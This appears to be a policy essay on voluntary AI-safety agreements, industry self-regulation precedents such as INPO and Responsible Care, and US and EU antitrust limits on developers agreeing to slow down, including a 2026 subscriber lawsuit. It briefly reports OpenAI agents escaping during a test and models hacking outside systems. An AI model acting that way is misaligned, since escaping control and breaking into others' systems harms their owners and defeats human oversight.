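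The firmest promise in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is that developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. Such controls would have been useful when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could claim to comply without changing what it does.

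Signatories also recognised the value of telling each other about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so two signatories could make opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking its commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic made a narrower and more definite commitment on December 5, when they promised to move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had reported these weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what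 to disclose.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods, although publishing would have brought either of them great scientific prestige. Withholding the methods protects the public only if both companies do it, because once one explains how to break the encryption, the other's restraint is useless. The two companies therefore depend on each other much as Bratman's travellers do.

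But the companies also had selfish reasons to stay silent, since publishing would have exposed their own customers to attack and angered the government. Nor did they agree to stop looking for weaknesses. They argued that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The episode is good evidence that the two companies can coordinate quickly when a danger is specific and their interests coincide. It is little help in predicting what they would do if restraint helped one at the other's expense.

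### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect their plants. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends around two weeks watching how people work, then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

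INPO keeps the grades confidential so that plant staff can be frank, but it announces them to the chief executives of all the utilities at a closed annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could shut their plants too. The industry's mutual insurer also charges higher premiums for plants with bad grades.

The best-known test of INPO came at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two most senior executives soon left. Going to the board was a strong sanction, but INPO used it only after the regulator had acted. Joseph Rees, who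 tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other*, thinks that INPO depends on the regulator's backing.

INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and the plants' operators gained experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

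INPO also seems to have encouraged group identification. Many of its early leaders had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought the Navy's standards with them. Engineers who inspected other companies' plants took what they learned back to their own. AI researchers also have similar training and often share a former employer. But an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn commercially valuable ideas, so developers want independent evaluators to do the inspections.

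When INPO began, utilities seldom competed directly and could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. But later events suggest that competition need not ruin such an arrangement. Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

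A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the precautions that prevent breakdowns also make money. One well-run reactor also takes very little business from another. AI developers lack both advantages, because caution usually delays their revenue and rivals can take their customers in the meantime.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to endorse a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But members reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

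In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

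Weak sanctions may also attract less careful companies. Lenox and Jennifer Nash found in 2003 that Responsible Care tended to attract companies that polluted more than their peers, while a forestry programme that did expel members tended to attract cleaner ones. If the same is true of AI, signing an agreement without penalties is very weak evidence that a company is careful.

Responsible Care had mixed results. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme cut accidents by about 70%. In a companion study, they estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside the programme.

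A likely explanation is that a major accident, such as Bhopal, makes the news and frightens people about the whole industry, while a little extra pollution goes unnoticed. Chemical companies were therefore hurt by each other's accidents but not by each other's emissions. AI agreements without penalties may likewise do more to prevent spectacular failures, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, than to stop developers from quietly cutting a month of testing.

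The association behind Responsible Care has required outside auditors to certify its members since the mid-2000s. The AI developers' White House accord includes outside auditors from the start, so on paper it is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s. But unlike INPO, it does not use inspectors from other companies, and nobody has promised to show each company's results to the heads of the others.

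### Are the agreements public relations?

A cynic would say that developers sign these agreements to calm the public and avoid legislation. The White House accord fits this view well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

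Someone who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work had a similar doubt about the planned standards body, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, according to 李. The number of agreements supports this suspicion. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories promised, in terms any company would accept, to make AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

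But a promise that a company makes for publicity can still constrain it. Critics could accuse Google of breaking its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro only because it had made one at Seoul. Legislators can also make a voluntary practice mandatory, as California did when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Those developers must now do part of what companies promised at Seoul, even if they signed only to look responsible.

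The publicity explanation also fits some agreements better than others. A company interested only in its image would prefer promises as vague as those about outside testing in the Paris Call. It would have had little reason to let a rival test its models in 2025 and publish the results, whatever they were. The White House deadlines fall in between, because the public will be able to see in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is competent.

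### Why no agreement limits speed

Between Amodei's essay in September and early December 2026, developers agreed to audits, shutdown mechanisms and common standards, but not to a limit on how fast they improve their models. Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would slow down, as Stan's article on the planned standards body reports, but the promise was unilateral.

The speed of AI development is harder to check than most of what the developers have agreed on. An inspector can easily find out whether a company has an auditor or a way to shut down a model. To enforce a speed limit, she would need an agreed measure of progress, such as the computing power used in training or the share of research done by AI agents. A developer could comply with a limit on either and still find another way to advance.

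A testing standard might slow development indirectly. If the planned standards body made members withhold any model that failed its tests, only developers whose safety work had fallen behind would have to wait. This is close to what Amodei means by pacing, and the companies would not have to agree on a speed. But it would slow releases more than development, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

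The developers have political reasons for caution too. Trump opposes a slowdown, and companies that had just signed his accord would have risked a quarrel with him by announcing one. They may also have feared antitrust action, since authorities normally punish competitors who agree to release better products more slowly.

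## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Customers usually gain when competitors are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations would earn more if both kept their prices high, but each does better by undercutting the other, so drivers pay less. Antitrust law keeps the stations in the dilemma by forbidding them to agree on prices. AI developers that agreed to be careful would also escape a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike price fixing, their agreement could protect people who never buy their products, but American courts give that difference less weight than one might expect.

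### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that competitors made an agreement and that it restrains competition unreasonably. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can bring cases. So can private plaintiffs, who receive three times their losses if they win.

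Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. They nearly always hurt buyers, so courts condemn them without examining their effects in each case. Courts assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, and defendants usually win these cases.

Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output. In a longer paper, Felstead notes that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to output restrictions. They may do so if they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or if competitors can't offer the product at all without common rules, as in college football. The first exception fits AI developers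 better, since they already sell AI models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

Companies can make an illegal agreement without meeting or writing anything down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make other cinemas charge more. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish a conspiracy.

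Companies that merely watch each other and act alike have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one company's chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out of the others' territories.

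A developer may legally slow down because it sees its rivals slowing down, but it risks breaking the law if the companies commit to one another to do so. This is awkward for rivals that share the safety goal, because a joint commitment would make their cooperation last but could also make it a conspiracy.

### Why public safety was no defence for the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who had to bid against each other would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings and bridges. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal.

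The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that judges could not revisit that choice for one industry. It wrote that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The Court therefore did not decide whether competitive bidding made bridges less safe. An engineer who thought bidding was dangerous could still refuse to bid, and the society could ask Congress to change the law.

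AI developers who defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be repeating the engineers' argument. They could not easily avoid the ruling by pointing out that an AI catastrophe would hurt outsiders, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

Developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that their agreement helps competition. For example, a common safety test might let customers compare the safety of different models, which would push developers to compete harder on quality. An agreement is therefore easier to defend when it treats safety as part of product quality than when it treats safety as a goal in itself. A lawyer could reply that preventing a catastrophe also protects competition, since a large enough one would kill the customers and destroy the market. That defence would be new, though it is close to the public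 safety defence that the Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

### How carmakers cooperated on smog

A case against American carmakers shows why courts are wary of competitors who say they are cooperating for the public good. By the early 1950s, scientists had linked Los Angeles's smog to car exhausts. The carmakers set up a joint research programme and in 1955 agreed to share their patents on pollution controls for free. The agreement looked public-spirited because any company that invented a good device would have to let the others use it.

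In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and fitting pollution controls, agreeing that none would publicise a solution to gain an advantage and that all would install new devices on the same date. It also alleged that in 1964 they had agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by other companies, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to the 1966 models.

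The carmakers settled later that year without admitting guilt, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They promised to license their existing patents free of charge and not to agree among themselves to hold back pollution controls.

The alleged scheme worked because pollution controls cost money and did little to sell cars. If every company had to share its inventions, none could gain by being first or had to fear that a rival would beat it. Officials also lost their best evidence of what was possible, because no carmaker would show that the others could do better.

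Developers that agreed to slow AI down would delay the product to allow time for protection, which is nearly the opposite of what the carmakers allegedly did in delaying the protection itself. But AI developers could repeat the carmakers' alleged conduct through their safety standards. If they agreed that nobody would do more testing than a common standard required, or jointly told regulators that stricter monitoring was impossible, the standard would limit how careful they were. An investigator could distinguish honest cooperation from this kind of agreement by asking whether each company remained free to be more careful than the rest.

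### The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

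The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

| Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|
| The July staff statement about competitive pressure | As a sign that coordination had begun months earlier |
| Amodei's essay of September 12 | As the offer |
| Replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day | As the acceptance |
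| Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver | As proof that the companies knew they were coordinating |
| Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | As proof that they meant to go ahead anyway |
| OpenAI's disclosure on September 15 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks | As the confirmation |

The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't allege that the companies are lying about the dangers. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also appeals to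 safety, warning that AI could "kill us all" if the companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements".

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and no ruling had been reported by early December. In their defence, they could point out that their leaders agreed only that the industry *should* slow down, and that none of them named a limit or a date. They could also cite *Twombly*, in which a chief executive's public remark about what was right did not turn similar behaviour into an agreement. The plaintiffs can reply that in *Interstate Circuit* an invitation and similar responses were enough to show an agreement. But the distributors in that case had changed how they did business, whereas the replies of September 12 were only public statements.

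The staff statement is weaker evidence still. Its signatories asked the government to act, and the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961). Using Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence of guilt is also hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' own view that companies may ask for an exemption. The weeks of private work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be more damaging, because outsiders don't know everything the companies discussed. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of those discussions.

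The plaintiffs would also struggle to prove their losses, because they would have to show how good ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the alleged agreement. OpenAI's two training halts in 2026 slowed its work, but OpenAI stopped alone and for its own stated reasons, and the plaintiffs accept that kind of restraint. An order against a future slowdown may be easier to win than damages for a past one.

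### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman did not think OpenAI needed to wait for a waiver.

Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the developers do together. The grades below are approximate, since Felstead stresses that an agreement's legality depends on its details.

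| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Developers learn how to find faults and go on competing | Revealing plans for unreleased models |
| Sharing incident reports | Low to moderate | Warnings prevent repeated accidents but can show how far a rival has got | Using the reports to time releases |
| Common standards | Moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason | Writing rules that shut out smaller companies |
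| Limits on the speed of development | High | A court may see a restriction of output | Setting a limit that has no link to a specific danger |

Altman's view of the first two forms of cooperation is well supported. Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released ones, and Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased ones for legal reasons. Developers could also break the law by agreeing not to undercut each other's prices, which would be price fixing even if they spent the extra money on safety research.

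Amodei's request makes more sense for limits on speed. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Its competitors then pause similar work until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on what binds the competitors:

- If each decides for itself and faces only public pressure, there is little risk, because they have made no agreement.
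- If they sign a contract to pause, they risk condemnation without any inquiry into its effects.
- If each separately hires the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, the arrangement may still restrict output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence.
- If a law requires them to pause, they don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

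The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it, which is one of the clearest promises any developer has made to put a rival's success first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it could hardly help a rival without an agreement, and Felstead thinks such an agreement might violate section 1.

A developer that doesn't want to slow down could also use antitrust law as an excuse. If Anthropic said it would pause but the law prevented it, OpenAI could point out that the law restricts only agreements, so Anthropic may pause alone. But a developer that believes pausing alone would achieve nothing has an honest reason to want an agreement.

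### Guidance, review letters and exemptions

Even a government waiver might not give Amodei what he wants. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away a private plaintiff's right to sue. Such a promise would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

| Remedy | Who must act | How far it protects developers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on cooperation between competitors | The Justice Department and the FTC | They show when the agencies are unlikely to sue, but don't bind courts |
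| A business review letter | The Justice Department, at the companies' request | It states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan |
| An existing law on joint research | The companies, by notifying the government | It guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but excludes restrictions on output |
| A new exemption | Congress | It could stop both government and private lawsuits |

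The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants such guidelines to specify which safety research is allowed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may be open to the idea.

Review letters suit companies that have a definite plan. They can take months, though the Justice Department promised answers within a week for some projects during the coronavirus pandemic. A letter describes the department's intentions at the time, which depend on who runs it. In 2019, under President Trump, the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the federal government required. It closed the case in 2020 without taking action, but the investigation may have discouraged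 other companies from making similar agreements. Developers planning a slowdown that Trump opposes could reasonably expect to be investigated too.

For stronger protection, Felstead suggests that Congress amend the joint research law to permit temporary, reviewable restrictions on output that address a specific danger. Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane favour a bill to protect cooperation on AI security, which they discuss in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

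Others think existing law leaves enough room. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, according to its summary, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers can do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. This is close to the mediation Amodei described, but the president has to want the agreement.

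The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts consulted in November. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance would help. One worried that a law written by Congress would soon be out of date. Another wanted regulation in advance because developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. One would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts anonymously and gives no vote count, but the quotations support its summary.

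The sharpest disagreement concerned the *Professional Engineers* ruling. One expert objected even to the idea that current law could allow a slowdown that suppressed competition only as far as safety required. The expert argued that this would let agencies weigh a social benefit against harm to competition, which the Supreme Court had arguably ruled out, and that other social aims would soon follow. If that is right, agency guidance can reassure developers about sharing tests and incident reports, but it can't make an agreement to limit speed legally safe. Congress would have to permit the limit or impose one itself.

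European law addresses the problem more directly, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. But Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Regulations give some joint research an automatic exemption on similar grounds. An agreement to slow AI development would have difficulty meeting these conditions, since its purpose is to delay one kind of technical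 progress. The EU's antitrust chief has said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies

Critics of an exemption suspect that the leading developers want to protect their position. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request "a ruse", though *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) still proposes a way to structure safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Amodei had publicly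 asked only for a narrow one.

Developers could profit from agreeing to slow down. Suppose two developers split a market worth 100 equally, and each spends 40 on improving its models to keep up with the other. Each earns 10. If they agree to halve that spending, they keep the same customers and each earns 30, while the customers wait longer for better models. The developers would want this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe.

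But the agreement also gives an opening to developers that haven't joined. If a newcomer keeps improving its models and takes 40 in sales, the two developers are left with 30 each and again earn 10 each. Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models could do this. A voluntary slowdown among the leaders is therefore a poor way to keep competitors out unless something else holds them back.

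Critics have most reason to worry when AI companies ask for both an antitrust exemption and new regulation. An exemption would let the leading companies stop outspending each other, and costly rules could stop smaller companies from taking advantage of that. On September 15, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

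Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device also sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped produce a letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable.

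However, a developer that sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe would also request both an antitrust exemption and rules for everyone else. It would need the exemption to coordinate with its rivals, and it would want the rules because a careless newcomer could cause the catastrophe too. The combination that worries Ferguson is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive.

The terms a developer will accept in an agreement to slow down can help show whether it wants safe AI or only wants to protect its lead. A developer protecting its lead would prefer private talks, standards written by the leading companies and a limit with no end date. One that wanted safe AI, whoever built it, could accept public records of the talks, standards written by independent authors and a limit that ended once the models passed their tests, even if a rival's model passed first.
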